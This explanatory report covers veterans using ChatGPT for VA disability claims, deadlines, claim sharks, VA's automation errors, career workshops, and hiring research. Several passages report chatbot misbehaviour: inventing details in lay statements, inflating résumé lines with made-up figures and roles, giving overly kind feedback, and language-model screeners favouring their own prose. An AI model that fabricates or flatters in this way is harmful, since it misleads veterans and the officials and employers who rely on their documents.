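VA has been more cautious. It uses some AI tools in suicide prevention, but officials have stressed that these are only for training and for supporting interventions led by clinicians, and that they do not engage with veterans, Nextgov reported. A clinician therefore has a chance to notice a tool's mistake before it affects anyone, a protection that a veteran using ChatGPT alone does not have.

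The exams that GAO reviewed were for servicemembers seeking disability benefits, and VA's contractors gave about 50,500 of them between May 2023 and April 2024. If someone screens positive for suicide risk, the clinician must assess how serious the risk is and, if it is high, contact the Veterans Crisis Line. The guidance towards support that OpenAI described to reporters instead leaves the user to make the call. The Pentagon's warm handovers have much the same weakness.

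About 67% of those examined had at least one positive mental health screen, most often for post-traumatic stress or depression. That share is too high to apply to everyone who leaves the military, because these servicemembers were all being evaluated for disability benefits. VA and the Pentagon had also altered two of the screening tests without checking that they still worked. The result still means that many people leave with problems that warrant further evaluation.

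Clinicians offered those who screened positive a referral to inTransition, a Pentagon programme that supports people with mental health care during the move, and 52% declined. VA does not record why, though officials told GAO that some may already have been in treatment. Others may not want to discuss their mental health with an examiner whose report will help determine their disability rating, and may find it easier to tell a chatbot.

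VA's approach also depends on the veteran being in its care. From 2023 to 2024, the suicide rate fell 4.8% among veterans enrolled in VA health care and rose 3.7% among those who were not, according to Slayton. The two groups differ in many ways, so one year's change doesn't prove that VA care made the difference. But it does suggest that ChatGPT could be most useful to a veteran who has never enrolled, is awake in the middle of the night and would not think of calling VA. It would be worth having if it reliably got that veteran to a human being, but it could be dangerous if it kept them talking to it instead.

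## Spring and summer 2026: veterans use chatbots for VA benefits claims

A claim for disability compensation involves a lot of writing and many rules. ChatGPT is well suited to the writing, but mistakes about the rules can cost a veteran thousands of dollars. VA's staff and software also make many such mistakes.

### How VA decides a claim

According to VA's *Evidence needed for your disability claim*, a veteran filing a first claim has to show that they have a current disability, that an event, injury or disease occurred during active service, and that the two are linked. A sailor with hearing loss might send an audiologist's test results, records showing that she worked in an engine room, and a doctor's opinion that the noise damaged her hearing. VA usually wants medical records or a medical opinion to establish the link. It may also accept lay evidence, which is written testimony from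 the veteran or anyone else who knows about the condition. A shipmate could write that she complained of ringing in her ears while aboard.

VA presumes that some conditions are linked to military service. A Vietnam veteran with a disease on the Agent Orange list has to show the diagnosis, its severity and qualifying service, but doesn't have to prove that the herbicide made him ill. If a chatbot's answer left out the presumption, he might pay a doctor for an opinion he didn't need.

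If VA accepts the link, it assigns a disability rating based on the evidence the veteran sends, records from other federal agencies, and often a medical exam that VA arranges. In 2026, monthly payments for a veteran without dependents ranged from $180.42 at 10% to $3,938.58 at 100% (Greenwood, 2026, *When will December 2026 VA disability payments arrive?*). The increases between ratings are uneven, and going from 90% to 100% adds almost $1,600 a month.

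Veterans with more than one condition often miscalculate their combined rating by adding the individual ratings together. VA applies each additional rating only to the health remaining after the earlier ones. VA's *About disability ratings* gives the example of a veteran with one condition rated at 50% and another at 30%. The first leaves 50% of full health, and the second takes away 30% of that, or 15 points. The combined value is 65%, which VA rounds to 70%. Adding the ratings gives 80%, which would overestimate the payment by $293.70 a month at 2026 rates.

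A chatbot that knows the method could also round too early. Suppose the same veteran has a third condition rated at 20%. Combining it with 65 gives 72, which VA rounds down to 70%. If the chatbot had already rounded 65 up to 70, it would get 76, which rounds up to 80%. The third condition adds nothing to the basic payment, although it could count later if one of the others gets worse. VA has a free calculator on the same web page, so veterans don't need to rely on a chatbot for this calculation.

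VA disability payment rates change every year. Congress passed a 3.6% increase in November 2026, effective from 1 December, according to *Veterans disability benefits are increasing next year* (Blake, 2026). President Trump has since signed it, according to *Veterans and survivors to receive 3.6% VA Disability COLA increase in 2027* (WBIW, 2026). The law firm article *2027 VA Disability Pay Rates and COLA* (Chisholm, 2026) puts the new monthly payment for a veteran rated 100% disabled with no dependents at $4,080.37. A chatbot that answers without looking up the rates this month could easily give the old figure, so it is safer to check VA's current rate table.

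### Deadlines

The most expensive mistakes probably involve dates. When VA grants a claim, it sets an effective date, the day from which the veteran can receive benefits. This is normally the day VA received the claim or the day the condition began, whichever is later. But if VA receives the claim within a year after the veteran leaves active service, the effective date can be the day after separation.

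VA's *Disability compensation effective dates* compares two veterans, Ric and Shaun, who both left the military on 30 September 2013 with hearing problems. VA received Ric's claim the following July and dated his benefits from 1 October 2013. Shaun's claim arrived on 15 November 2014, about six weeks after the one-year deadline, so his benefits began that day. He lost more than a year of payments, which would be worth over $7,000 at the 2026 rate for his 30% rating.

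Everyone who qualifies for OpenAI's free year is still serving or has left the military within the past 12 months, so this rule may be the most valuable thing ChatGPT could tell them about benefits. Telling them only that they can file at any time would be accurate but could cost them a year's payments. Those still serving can file early through a programme called Benefits Delivery at Discharge, which requires their service treatment records for the current period of service and a completed health self-assessment.

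Another one-year limit begins when VA decides the claim. A veteran who disagrees generally has a year from the date of the decision letter to request a higher-level review, in which a more senior employee looks at the same evidence, or to appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. A supplemental claim, which asks VA to decide again based on new and relevant evidence, can be filed later, but filing it within the year usually preserves the original effective date, which a later filing usually loses.

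VA can also backdate an increase for a condition that has worsened, but only if it receives the claim within a year of the date when the veteran can show the change. A change in the law may start another one-year period. A chatbot could quote one of these rules correctly to someone whose case falls under a different one. Trained staff find the subject hard too. Thomas told Congress in July 2026 that the PACT Act, a 2022 law that extended benefits for toxic exposures, had further complicated decisions about when payments should begin. Anyone near a deadline is better off relying on the decision letter and VA's website, or asking an accredited representative.

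When OpenAI announced the free year, it gave no figures for how often ChatGPT answers such questions correctly. Users can run a small test with VA's published examples, which include the answers. They could give ChatGPT Shaun's dates, ask when his benefits should start, and see whether it mentions the year he missed. Changing the dates and the condition would make the test fairer, since the model may have learned VA's examples from the web. A good result would show that ChatGPT can apply that rule, but not that it will mention the rule when it matters to someone who hasn't asked about it.

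### Chip's supplemental claim

The War Horse, a news organisation that covers the military, reported in 2026 on a veteran who used ChatGPT for a VA claim. It identified him only as Chip, to protect his medical privacy. Chip, who is about 80, was a radio relay operator and repairman in the Marine Corps during the Vietnam War and later developed software. In 2025 he entered his symptoms from post-traumatic stress and a cancer related to Agent Orange into ChatGPT, and asked it to write a narrative for a supplemental claim. He proofread it several times and sent it to VA. A month and a half later, VA gave him a 100% rating, which raised his monthly payment by $2,000.

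The draft may well have helped, because a claims processor with hundreds of pages to read will find the important facts more easily if they are set out clearly. But Chip's other circumstances could also explain the result. An increase of $2,000 is roughly the gap between 100% and a rating of 70% or 80%, so he probably had a high rating already. If his cancer was on the Agent Orange list, he didn't have to prove that his service caused it. VA also rates many cancers at 100% while they are active. He might have received the same decision with the same medical records and a narrative he wrote himself, or almost no narrative.

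A single success is also little evidence of how often chatbots help. Veterans whose AI-assisted claims failed may never learn why, and a reporter is less likely to hear from them. To measure how often chatbots help, a researcher would need to compare many similar claims prepared with and without one, preferably after randomly choosing which veterans could use one.

VA's decisions are also too erratic for one result to reveal much about the paperwork. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026) describes Paul Rushing, an Army veteran who had a stroke at 54 and believes that toxic chemicals at Fort Polk in Louisiana made him ill. In July 2026 he sent VA the kind of evidence it asks for, a note in which a VA physician linked more of his health problems to his service. VA denied the claim within days, and the person who decided it had not assessed the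 new evidence, according to documents that NOTUS reviewed.

### What ChatGPT can add to a claim

ChatGPT can help most with existing material. It can put a decision letter into plain English and identify which required elements VA found missing, or turn ten years of clinic visits into a dated history. It can also compare a draft claim with VA's published list of evidence and flag gaps, such as a documented injury and diagnosis that no doctor has connected. The user can check each of these answers against a document, but uploading letters and medical records to a personal ChatGPT account raises the same privacy problems as any other upload.

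ChatGPT can't supply evidence that a claim is missing. If it writes that an old knee injury probably caused a veteran's back pain, that is not a medical opinion, and the veteran still needs a health-care provider to reach that conclusion. For a claim that an existing condition has worsened, VA will accept either medical records or lay evidence, so a well-written statement may help more than it would in a first claim.

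Chatbots are both useful and risky for writing lay statements. Many veterans find it hard to describe a bad back or a difficult year in writing, but a chatbot asked for a "strong" statement may invent plausible details, such as the date of a fall or the number of nights a week that pain interrupts sleep. The veteran signs the statement, and if it conflicts with the medical records, a claims processor may also doubt the parts that are true. It is safer to write down the facts first, however roughly, and ask ChatGPT only to put them in order. Chip's repeated proofreading is the part of his method most worth copying.

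ChatGPT also can't represent anyone. An accredited representative can deal with VA on the veteran's behalf, see the claims file and recognise a mistake that the local office keeps making. A veteran could use ChatGPT to prepare a timeline and a list of questions for the first meeting with a representative.

### Accreditation, fees and "claim sharks"

Under federal law, only accredited representatives may prepare and present claims for other people. Help with a first claim is supposed to be free, and accredited lawyers and claims agents generally may charge only for work done after VA's first decision, such as work on a review or an appeal.

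A large industry of unaccredited companies, which critics call "claim sharks", nevertheless charges veterans for help with claims. A 2025 investigation by The War Horse and NPR found that some charge five times the monthly increase in a veteran's payment, a fee that can exceed $20,000. Over ten years VA had sent more than 40 warning letters to 38 companies, and at least 29 still appeared to be operating. Task & Purpose's *VA responds to worries about new focus on ‘telltale signs’ of fraud* explains that the letters have little force because Congress removed the criminal penalties from the law in 2006.

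Some customers think the fee was worth paying. Gage Coons, a Navy veteran, told The War Horse that Disabled American Veterans had helped him for free, but the process took more than six months and ended with a 50% rating. A company called Veteran Benefits Guide then sent him to several doctors and assembled the paperwork. A couple of months later VA rated him at 90%, and he owed the company about $5,000. At the 2026 rates for a veteran without dependents, the increase in monthly compensation would cover that fee in a little over four months. As evidence, his case has the same weakness as Chip's, since another free representative might have got him the same rating. But it does show that people pay because the company is quick and does the work for them.

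Many of the companies argue that they only advise veterans, who then file for themselves. One of them, Trajector, told VA that it prepares "the person—not the claim". VA replied that this was "a distinction without a difference". By late 2025, at least nine states had banned unaccredited companies from charging fees, while at least six had legalized claims consulting. In Congress, the GUARD VA Benefits Act would restore the federal criminal penalties. The Military Officers Association of America supports the bill in *AI, the VA, and Fraud*.

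Lawmakers wrote these rules with people and firms in mind. A veteran who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a statement is still filing his own claim, much as he might with a word processor, and that hardly seems like representation. A company that sells software built to assemble VA claims is a harder case. VA's answer to Trajector suggests that it would not accept the argument that customers submit the claims themselves. But that answer concerned a consulting firm, so it does not settle how the law treats software.

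VetClaims.ai, founded in 2024, charges a flat $1,250. Its founder, the Army veteran Lukas Simianer, told The War Horse that nobody should be charging $10,000 for a VA claim. The company had received no warning letter by the time of the investigation, but that doesn't amount to approval. It is on poor terms with the representatives who help veterans for free. *2 veterans battle in court and online over defamation, for-profit claims processing* (Jowers, 2026) reported that Andrew Tangen, who runs a county veterans' office in Illinois, is suing Simianer and the company over social media posts that accused Tangen of backing fraudsters to protect a monopoly.

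General chatbots may hurt the claim sharks more than VA's letters have. A veteran with a free year of ChatGPT Plus can get much of the explanation and drafting that these companies sell, and take the result to an accredited representative without paying anyone. But a chatbot can't arrange medical exams, which were a large part of what Coons paid for.

### The planned scan of medical questionnaires

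In early 2026 many veterans worried that VA would use AI to look for fraud in their files. James Smith II, a VA benefits official, had told a House subcommittee about a tool that would scan Disability Benefits Questionnaires (DBQs), the forms on which medical examiners record a veteran's condition. Stars and Stripes at first reported that VA would use AI to look for exaggerated or invented medical evidence in claims going back to 2010. But VA spokesperson Peter Kasperowicz then told Task & Purpose that the system was "not an AI tool" and was meant to catch organised fraud rings posing as medical providers. He promised that no veteran would lose a claim or benefit because of it.

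Both accounts are partly true. Smith told Congress that the tool, based on Microsoft's Power BI, could analyse just over a million questionnaires dating back to 2010. Kasperowicz said it was "forward-looking only" and that VA would not use it to revisit finished cases. These statements are compatible if VA studies the old forms for patterns and then checks only new ones, which is roughly how MOAA describes the plan. A follow-up report that MOAA cites found that the software has AI features, but that VA did not intend to use them in the review.

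The "telltale signs" Smith described, such as missing information in the signature block or an examiner whose address is more than 100 miles from the veteran's home, have little to do with the writing itself. Tangen, who supports the idea, pointed out that distance is a poor clue because many mental health appointments take place by video.

VA's description of the scan doesn't suggest that it will look for AI-written text, and a personal statement like Chip's is a different document from a DBQ. So the scan is no reason to avoid using ChatGPT for a statement. But it would be foolish to have ChatGPT fill in the examiner's findings on a DBQ and then look for a doctor to sign them. That would invite suspicion even without a scan, and a DBQ is only useful if it contains the examiner's own judgement.

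VA is also experimenting with AI for much the same task. At a congressional hearing in April 2026, Representative Jack Bergman mentioned a pilot, running since August 2025, in which AI fills in these questionnaires from veterans' medical records so that fewer people need an in-person exam. The War Horse noted that VA's website listed a similar programme as not yet deployed.

### Errors in VA's own automation

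VA's main tool for disability claims is Automated Decision Support, part of a $485 million contract with IBM. It searches a veteran's file and federal records for important evidence and summarizes it for the employee who decides the claim. Gathering and making sense of evidence used to take about 86% of the time a claim was pending, according to Paul Shute, a former VA official who directed benefits automation. VA now uses the tool for more than 170 diagnostic codes.

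An early audit by VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) found that the system missed relevant information and failed to recognise duplicates, which led to inaccurate decisions. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) also stressed that employees must still search the evidence themselves, even when they have the system's summary. VA told The War Horse that it had since made multiple improvements, and the inspector general signed off on its progress in December 2025. Jason Anderson, who decided claims for VA until May 2025, found the tool "really hit or miss". He got through more claims with it, but he often had to find what it had missed.

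VA has automated some claims from survivors of deceased veterans much further. Task & Purpose reported that for these claims, the software extracts data from documents such as death certificates, applies fixed rules and generates the decision. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found problems in nearly all automated decisions and letters, according to Thomas. Many were errors of form, and at least 8,000 decisions or letters omitted findings in the family's favour or had other defects. VA OIG found legal errors in at least 2% of decisions, which led to an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments. VA also checked automated claims less rigorously than ordinary ones. It objected to any implication that it should use identical checklists for both, and the inspector general replied that he had not proposed this.

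This audit is separate from the debate about disability claims. At a House hearing in July 2026, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, Robert Orifici, said that every disability claim is decided by a trained employee, "not by AI or automation", as FedScoop reported. Another senior official, Margarita Devlin, told lawmakers that automation "will not deny a claim", according to GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. Both statements can be true even though software has granted survivors' claims by itself, because Orifici was describing disability claims and Devlin was describing denials. VA has also indefinitely paused a tool that would have proposed disability ratings for employees to approve.

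However, careful human review depends on employees having enough time for it. VA employees told NOTUS that their managers judge them mainly on speed, and the benefits arm has lost 2,400 claims processors under the Trump administration. Derek Debus, a lawyer who handles veterans' cases, said some staff have an incentive to click "approve" because the AI has found nothing wrong. The veteran then loses the protection that Orifici described, even though an employee has technically made the decision.

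VA's published accuracy figures have improved over the same period. The War Horse found that VA decided about 94% of individual medical issues correctly over three months, against a target of 98%, and processed about 84% of whole claims without error. NOTUS reported a similar rate for whole claims in August 2026, up from about 79% in 2024. The rate for whole claims is lower than the rate for individual issues because a claim often covers several conditions. If VA had a 94% chance of getting each of three conditions right, independently of the others, it would get all three right about 83% of the time.

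Even so, roughly one claim in six contains an error. VA processed a record 3.11 million compensation claims in 2026, according to Greenwood, so around half a million may have contained errors, though not every error changes the payment. The true number could be higher, because VA's reviewers use a limited checklist. Lisa Van Haeren of the inspector general's office told NOTUS that her auditors look for any conflict with law or policy and find more errors than VA does.

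VA denied 35% of claims in fiscal year 2024 and 39% in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. The increase might reflect hasty decisions or weaker claims. The number of pending higher-level reviews has doubled since January 2025, but Devlin told Congress that the share of decisions people appeal has stayed at around 11%, so at least part of the growth in appeals comes from VA deciding more claims. The average wait for a decision has fallen from about five months at the start of 2025 to under three, and a veteran with no income may prefer a quick decision with some risk of error to a careful one next year.

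In his July testimony, Thomas warned that it can be hard to establish who is accountable for a decision made with generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. That would complicate an appeal by a veteran. VA expects generative AI to take on more of the work on claims, including preliminary decisions, though it had not yet completed 15 of the 43 recommendations that GAO had made about disability compensation since 2021. VA requested $47.8 million for "Decision Intelligence and Automation" in fiscal year 2027, an increase of $4.7 million, according to Government Executive (2026).

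Complaints continued in November 2026, when VA employees described an automated tool whose mistakes can delay benefits or lead VA to deny them, according to *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026). The employees are well placed to see such mistakes, but the word "soar" in the title is hard to reconcile with VA's published accuracy rates. When NOTUS put similar criticism to VA in August, spokesperson Quinn Slaven replied that internal measures showed accuracy rising and credited the administration's approach with the much smaller backlog. Both sides could be right if the tool introduces new errors while newer staff, hired in large numbers after the PACT Act, make fewer of the old ones.

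A chatbot could help veterans check VA decisions with little risk. A veteran can ask ChatGPT to list all the evidence a decision mentions and compare it with what he sent. Rushing's first denial letter discussed medical issues that had nothing to do with him, apparently copied from someone else's file. ChatGPT could probably have spotted that in seconds, and a representative could then have asked VA to correct it.

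## Summer and autumn 2026: job-search help and training events

Most of OpenAI's help for veterans has been with the job search, where veterans can catch a chatbot's mistakes more easily than in a benefits claim. The company began with the 100 chats and added workshops during 2026. There is less evidence that this help leads to jobs. Economists have run several good experiments on AI and job applications, many on freelance websites, with mixed results.

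### Translating a military career

The armed services give every job a code, but few recruiters outside the defence industry would know that a 92Y in the Army is a unit supply specialist. Printz (2026), in *Transition programs help veterans bridge gap to civilian career*, describes veterans who know their own skills but face employers who see only unfamiliar titles and acronyms. Older screening software matches keywords, so a search for "inventory management" can miss a sergeant who wrote "property accountability". Software that uses a large language model will probably recognize the two phrases as similar, but the manager who reads the shortlist may not know what the military phrase means.

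Evaluation reports are a natural source for a résumé, but sergeants and officers write them for promotion boards, in a terse style full of abbreviations. Here is an invented but typical line about an Army supply sergeant: "Maintained 100% accountability of $8.2M in MTOE property for 130-Soldier company; zero FLIPLs; trained 3 Soldiers on GCSS-Army." MTOE property is the equipment the Army authorises a unit to hold. A FLIPL is an investigation into who should pay for lost or damaged property. GCSS-Army is the Army's logistics software, which runs on SAP, a business system that many large companies use.

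A fair civilian version would be "Kept inventory records for $8.2 million of equipment in a 130-person organisation, with no loss investigations. Trained three colleagues on SAP-based logistics software." If she asks a chatbot to make that stronger, she could easily get "Directed an $8.2 million supply budget and led a team of 130, cutting losses by 15% as a certified SAP user."

Nearly all of the stronger version is wrong. The $8.2 million was the value of the property, and she may never have controlled a budget. She kept records for a company of 130 but did not lead it. The 15% has no basis, and training soldiers on a system doesn't make her certified in it. Even the fair version needs careful wording about losses. A soldier who admits losing something can sometimes pay for it without an investigation, so "no loss investigations" may be true even if "no losses" is not. The job title "supply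 chain manager" would match more searches than "inventory supervisor", but it implies that she dealt with suppliers, freight and contracts. She should keep only what she could explain to an interviewer who knows warehouses.

Chatbots can also leave out the best material, because it isn't in the evaluation. Perhaps she rebuilt the records after a bad predecessor, or ran the supply room alone for three months. It helps to have ChatGPT ask about such things before it writes. *ChatGPT for Career Readiness* (2026), OpenAI Academy's handout for a July workshop, includes a suggested prompt that tells ChatGPT to ask one question at a time, invent nothing, and flag whatever the user needs to verify.

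In the same handout, the trainers tell participants not to give ChatGPT sensitive information, including their Social Security number, anything about their bank account, health or security clearance, and private records of their service or family. This is hard to reconcile with one of the 100 chats, which has the user submit evaluation reports and training records for analysis. The handout is the better guide, because an evaluation names other people and may reveal where a unit was and what it was doing. The supply sergeant can describe her duties in general terms without uploading the document. If a defence contractor wants to know about her clearance, she can add it to the finished résumé by hand.

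### Practising interviews and comparing offers

Voice mode works well for mock interviews like those in the 100 chats, because people often notice their jargon only when they say it aloud. The July handout suggests preparing five likely questions and three stories in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result). The supply sergeant might describe the arrival of a new commander, having to find every item in the company within a few weeks, how she divided up the count, and what was missing at the end. Many veterans say "we" out of habit when an interviewer wants to know what they did themselves, and ChatGPT can point that out.

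However, ChatGPT has no information on a particular hiring manager's priorities, and its feedback is often too kind unless the user asks for blunt criticism. A friend who has never served and will admit to not understanding an answer may be a better judge.

Comparing job offers is mostly arithmetic, but people leaving the military can easily overlook some differences. The military's housing and food allowances are untaxed, so a civilian salary equal to someone's total military pay would leave them with less to spend. If one employer offers $12,000 a year more than another but rents near its office are $1,000 a month higher, the higher salary is the worse offer, because the extra rent equals the extra pay before tax is taken out. ChatGPT can set out such a comparison in a minute and add things people forget, such as health premiums and retirement contributions. Figures from the offer letters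 and real rental listings are safer to use than ChatGPT's own estimates, which may be out of date.

### AI Ready Veteran

AI Ready Veteran, a nonprofit in Jacksonville, Florida, has built much of this into tools for people who don't know what to ask. Its founder, Stephen Hudson, spent 20 years in the Navy as a data analyst, then worked in business and taught at a college. The nonprofit launched its first tools in May 2024, a year and a half before OpenAI made its offer to veterans. By January 2026 it had more than 1,000 users, according to OpenAI Academy's *A coach for the hardest career change* (2026).

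The tools are custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that Hudson's organisation has set up with instructions for particular tasks. *AI Ready Veteran* (Hudson, 2025) describes five "coaches", for the transition itself, the career search, starting a business, education and family life. Veterans and their relatives register on the website, choose a coach for free and answer a few questions. The résumé builder asks about military roles and rewrites them in language a civilian employer would understand. The education coach compares universities' admission requirements and tuition fees. Other tools write scripts for negotiating a salary or guide the user through registering a veteran-owned business.

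The interview coach simulates a series of interviews, from human resources up to a vice-president, and users can practise aloud. The transition coach also helps after someone has started work, for example with how colleagues give feedback and when to take a problem to a more senior manager. Hudson calls this part "a culture shock" for people used to a tight chain of command. Including this help is sensible, since so many veterans leave their first civilian job within about a year.

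A custom GPT saves beginners from having to write good instructions, but it still runs on ChatGPT and can make the same mistakes. At one workshop, a naval officer who was about to leave active duty watched the tool list her civilian skills and name companies "looking for people just like her". She would have had to look for actual vacancies to find out whether these were excellent leads or reasonable guesses about an industry. Her story and the 1,000 users show that veterans want this kind of help, but not how many found work through it. "I can't get the job for them," Hudson said, adding that his tools prepare people for the interview and give them confidence.

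### The workshops

OpenAI's own training programme has reached about as many people. OpenAI says that by Veterans Day 2026, close to 1,000 people with ties to the military had attended more than a dozen sessions run by OpenAI Academy and its partners, and another seven were due by the end of December. That averages fewer than 80 people a session. The total is small compared with the roughly 200,000 people who leave the military each year, and it probably includes spouses and veterans who left long ago.

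Nearly 100 veterans and active-duty servicemembers attended a workshop in Reston, Virginia, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says 20,000 Veterans and Transitioning Servicemembers Have Claimed a Free Year* (2026). OpenAI Academy lists a two-hour session there on 13 March 2026. Veterans who work at OpenAI were to talk about their careers, and participants were then to split into small groups based on their familiarity with AI. Veterans Forge helped to run the session, as did the AI Collective's chapter in Hampton Roads, the part of Virginia around the Norfolk naval base.

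The same partners held an event in Augusta, Georgia, on 22 August. It lasted four hours, half of which went to registration, a break and lunch, according to OpenAI Academy's agenda. Beginners and intermediate users learned the basics of ChatGPT and how to apply it to their careers, while advanced users worked on more complicated prompts and workflows. Everyone then had 45 minutes to practice with helpers in the room.

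In June, the partners ran a workshop for military spouses with Regent University. OpenAI Academy's *Empowering Military Spouses Through AI* advertised it to both complete beginners and people already using ChatGPT. Veterans can't share the free year with a spouse, so the workshop is one of the few parts of the campaign open to spouses.

Newsroom America reported that more than 80 members of the American Legion attended three sessions at its national convention in Louisville, Kentucky. Many Legion members left the military decades ago and could not claim the free year either. OpenAI Academy also completed a six-event series with Veterans Forge. It announced November events in St. Louis, Dallas and San Antonio with NPower, a nonprofit that trains people for technology jobs. It also planned a November event in Nashville with Veterans Forge and Wounded Warrior Project, and a half-hour online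 session.

According to the NPower handout from July, participants practise identifying skills that would transfer to a civilian job, writing truthful résumé lines and networking messages, comparing a job advertisement with their own background, and answering interview questions. They learn to state the task in each request to ChatGPT, provide the necessary background, describe the output they want, and decide which facts to check. They can try this on a sample career profile and a made-up job advertisement before using their own material. Their homework for the following week includes improving one section of a résumé and going over the results with someone they trust.

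The training is more careful than OpenAI's advertising. Trainers tell people never to use ChatGPT to invent experience or results, and warn that it can't guarantee an interview or a job. People can probably learn to spot an invented percentage in two hours, but it is less clear that they will keep checking when they are tired and have already sent dozens of applications.

OpenAI could inexpensively test whether its workshops help veterans find work, which would be much more informative than attendance figures. When more people register than a room can hold, it could choose attendees by lottery and, six months later, ask both those admitted and those turned away whether they had found work.

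### Three veterans in OpenAI's announcement

In its Veterans Day post, OpenAI instead told the stories of three users. Tilak Bhatnagar, an Air Force veteran, used his free year to prepare for a dozen interviews, describe his experience to civilian employers and choose between job offers. He now works for a technology company. Sadarian Bell, also an Air Force veteran, used ChatGPT to write a civilian résumé based on nearly ten years in military health care and to practise his interview answers aloud. He said it had become his career coach. Kelli Ramirez, a Navy veteran, used it to organise her ideas and learn how to publish through Amazon, and has since published two books.

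The stories are believable and show what a motivated person can do with the subscription. Bell's planning is worth copying because he began more than a year before he left. But OpenAI chose these people from more than 20,000, and companies rarely advertise customers who applied for many jobs and heard nothing. Bhatnagar was evidently an attractive candidate, since employers had already invited him to a dozen interviews. Ramirez's books show that ChatGPT can help with a project outside the job market, but he didn't need an employer's approval to publish through Amazon.

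### Whether AI help gets people hired

The most encouraging experiment, described in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023), took place before ChatGPT existed. The researchers worked with a large online freelance marketplace, where 480,948 people signed up in June and July 2021. They randomly gave half of these people software that underlined mistakes in their profiles, which serve as résumés, and suggested corrections. The software did not write anything for them.

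The main analysis covered the 194,700 people who completed a profile and got the marketplace's approval. About 3.1% of those without the software found work in their first month. The share was a quarter of a percentage point higher among those who had it, or about one more person for every 400. This is a relative increase of 8% (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). Employers rated the two groups almost identically, at 8.84 and 8.835 out of ten, so they apparently did not regret the extra hires.

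Van Inwegen and colleagues tested two explanations of why good writing helps people get jobs. It might make the facts clearer, or employers might take it as a signal that the applicant is a good worker. If it were mainly a signal, writing help would have led employers to hire worse people and regret it. That did not happen, so the researchers favoured the first explanation.

This is good news for veterans, because job codes like "92Y" are unclear to civilian employers. But the software mostly helped poor spellers, and over 80% of the people in the analysis lived in countries where English is not the native language. Only 14% lived in the United States, and the software did not noticeably improve their spelling. The estimated effect on hiring was similar for Americans, but too imprecise to rely on. ChatGPT can do far more than correct spelling, so it might help a supply sergeant more than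 this software would have, though it might help her competitors just as much.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what happens when everyone can write well, using data from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short coding jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. Galdin said in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there get around 60 applications within a few minutes. Before chatbots, a proposal tailored to the job was a sign that the applicant had read the advertisement and made an effort, and such applicants were more likely to finish the work successfully. At that time, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another improved the applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250.

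Most of that advantage disappeared once large language models were widely used. Employers paid much less attention to tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, the more tailored ones tended to come from applicants who had spent less effort on them.

The researchers then built a model of the market from the older data and simulated what would happen if written proposals conveyed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. This is an extreme case, and the figures don't measure ChatGPT's actual effect on hiring. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it raises a problem for veterans, because people whose careers are hard to judge from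 a list of job titles need a good letter more than people who have worked for well-known companies. ChatGPT may help weak applicants while removing one way for strong applicants with unfamiliar backgrounds to stand out.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the AI tool on the same website by comparing changes in applications between workers with and without access to it. In the September 2025 version of the paper, access led to more tailored letters and more callbacks from employers, and weaker writers improved their letters the most. In the current version, workers who used the tool saw no gain in callbacks. The link between tailoring and hiring fell by 77.9% for bids without AI help and by 122.3% for bids with it, so among AI-assisted bids, more tailored letters did slightly worse, if anything.

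The drop for unassisted bids is more troubling because it suggests that employers began to give less weight to all letters. A veteran who spends an evening writing his own may therefore get less credit than he would have in 2022.

Cover letters outside freelance websites may have the same problem. *Labor market signals* (2026), which the Journal of Labor Economics has accepted, found that large language models improved letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using the models, they placed more value on good letters written without them. So it would make sense for veterans to let ChatGPT write the opening and closing, and to spend their own time on the paragraph about their experience.

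Economists disagree about whether AI makes job applications less informative. In Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Bo Cowgill argues that it depends on the circumstances. AI can make all applicants look alike, but it can also make differences in skill clearer. That might happen if the best candidates also get the most out of the tool, for example because they know which of their achievements matter.

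None of these studies focused on veterans, and a freelancer bidding for a website job is in a different position from a sergeant applying to run a warehouse, because interviews, references and background checks count for more in permanent jobs. Judging by the experiments, ChatGPT probably helps when an employer would otherwise misunderstand an application, but there is little reason to expect that polishing an already clear one will bring more interviews.

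### When software reads the résumé

Employers also use language models to screen applicants, and these models appear to favor their own writing. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 real résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. They removed the summary at the top of each résumé and had several models, including GPT-4o, write a new one from the rest. Each model then chose the better of two summaries of the same person, usually with no other information about that person.

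After controlling for writing quality, the researchers found that the major models preferred their own summaries to human ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. At 82 points, a model chose its own summary about 91 times out of 100 and the human one about 9 times. In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, models shortlisted applicants who had used the same model 23% to 60% more often than equally qualified people who had written their own résumés. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

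The effect may be smaller with real employers, which would weaken what seems like a strong reason to use ChatGPT. The models in the comparisons were given only the summaries and no particular job to fill, whereas a real screening program would also check for the required experience. GPT-4o and the other models tested are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Employers can also reduce the bias. Xu and colleagues cut it by 17% to 63% by telling the model to ignore who had written the text, or by adding the votes of smaller models. Applicants usually can't know which model an employer uses. But GPT-4o, at least, showed no consistent preference for its own summaries over those of other AI models, so which chatbot an applicant uses may matter less than whether they use one.

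The safest approach is probably for the sergeant to have ChatGPT draft the few lines at the top of the résumé and then correct them. That should be enough for any screening software that favors ChatGPT's prose. The facts about the sergeant matter more to the people who read the résumé afterwards.

### The job market for veterans in 2026

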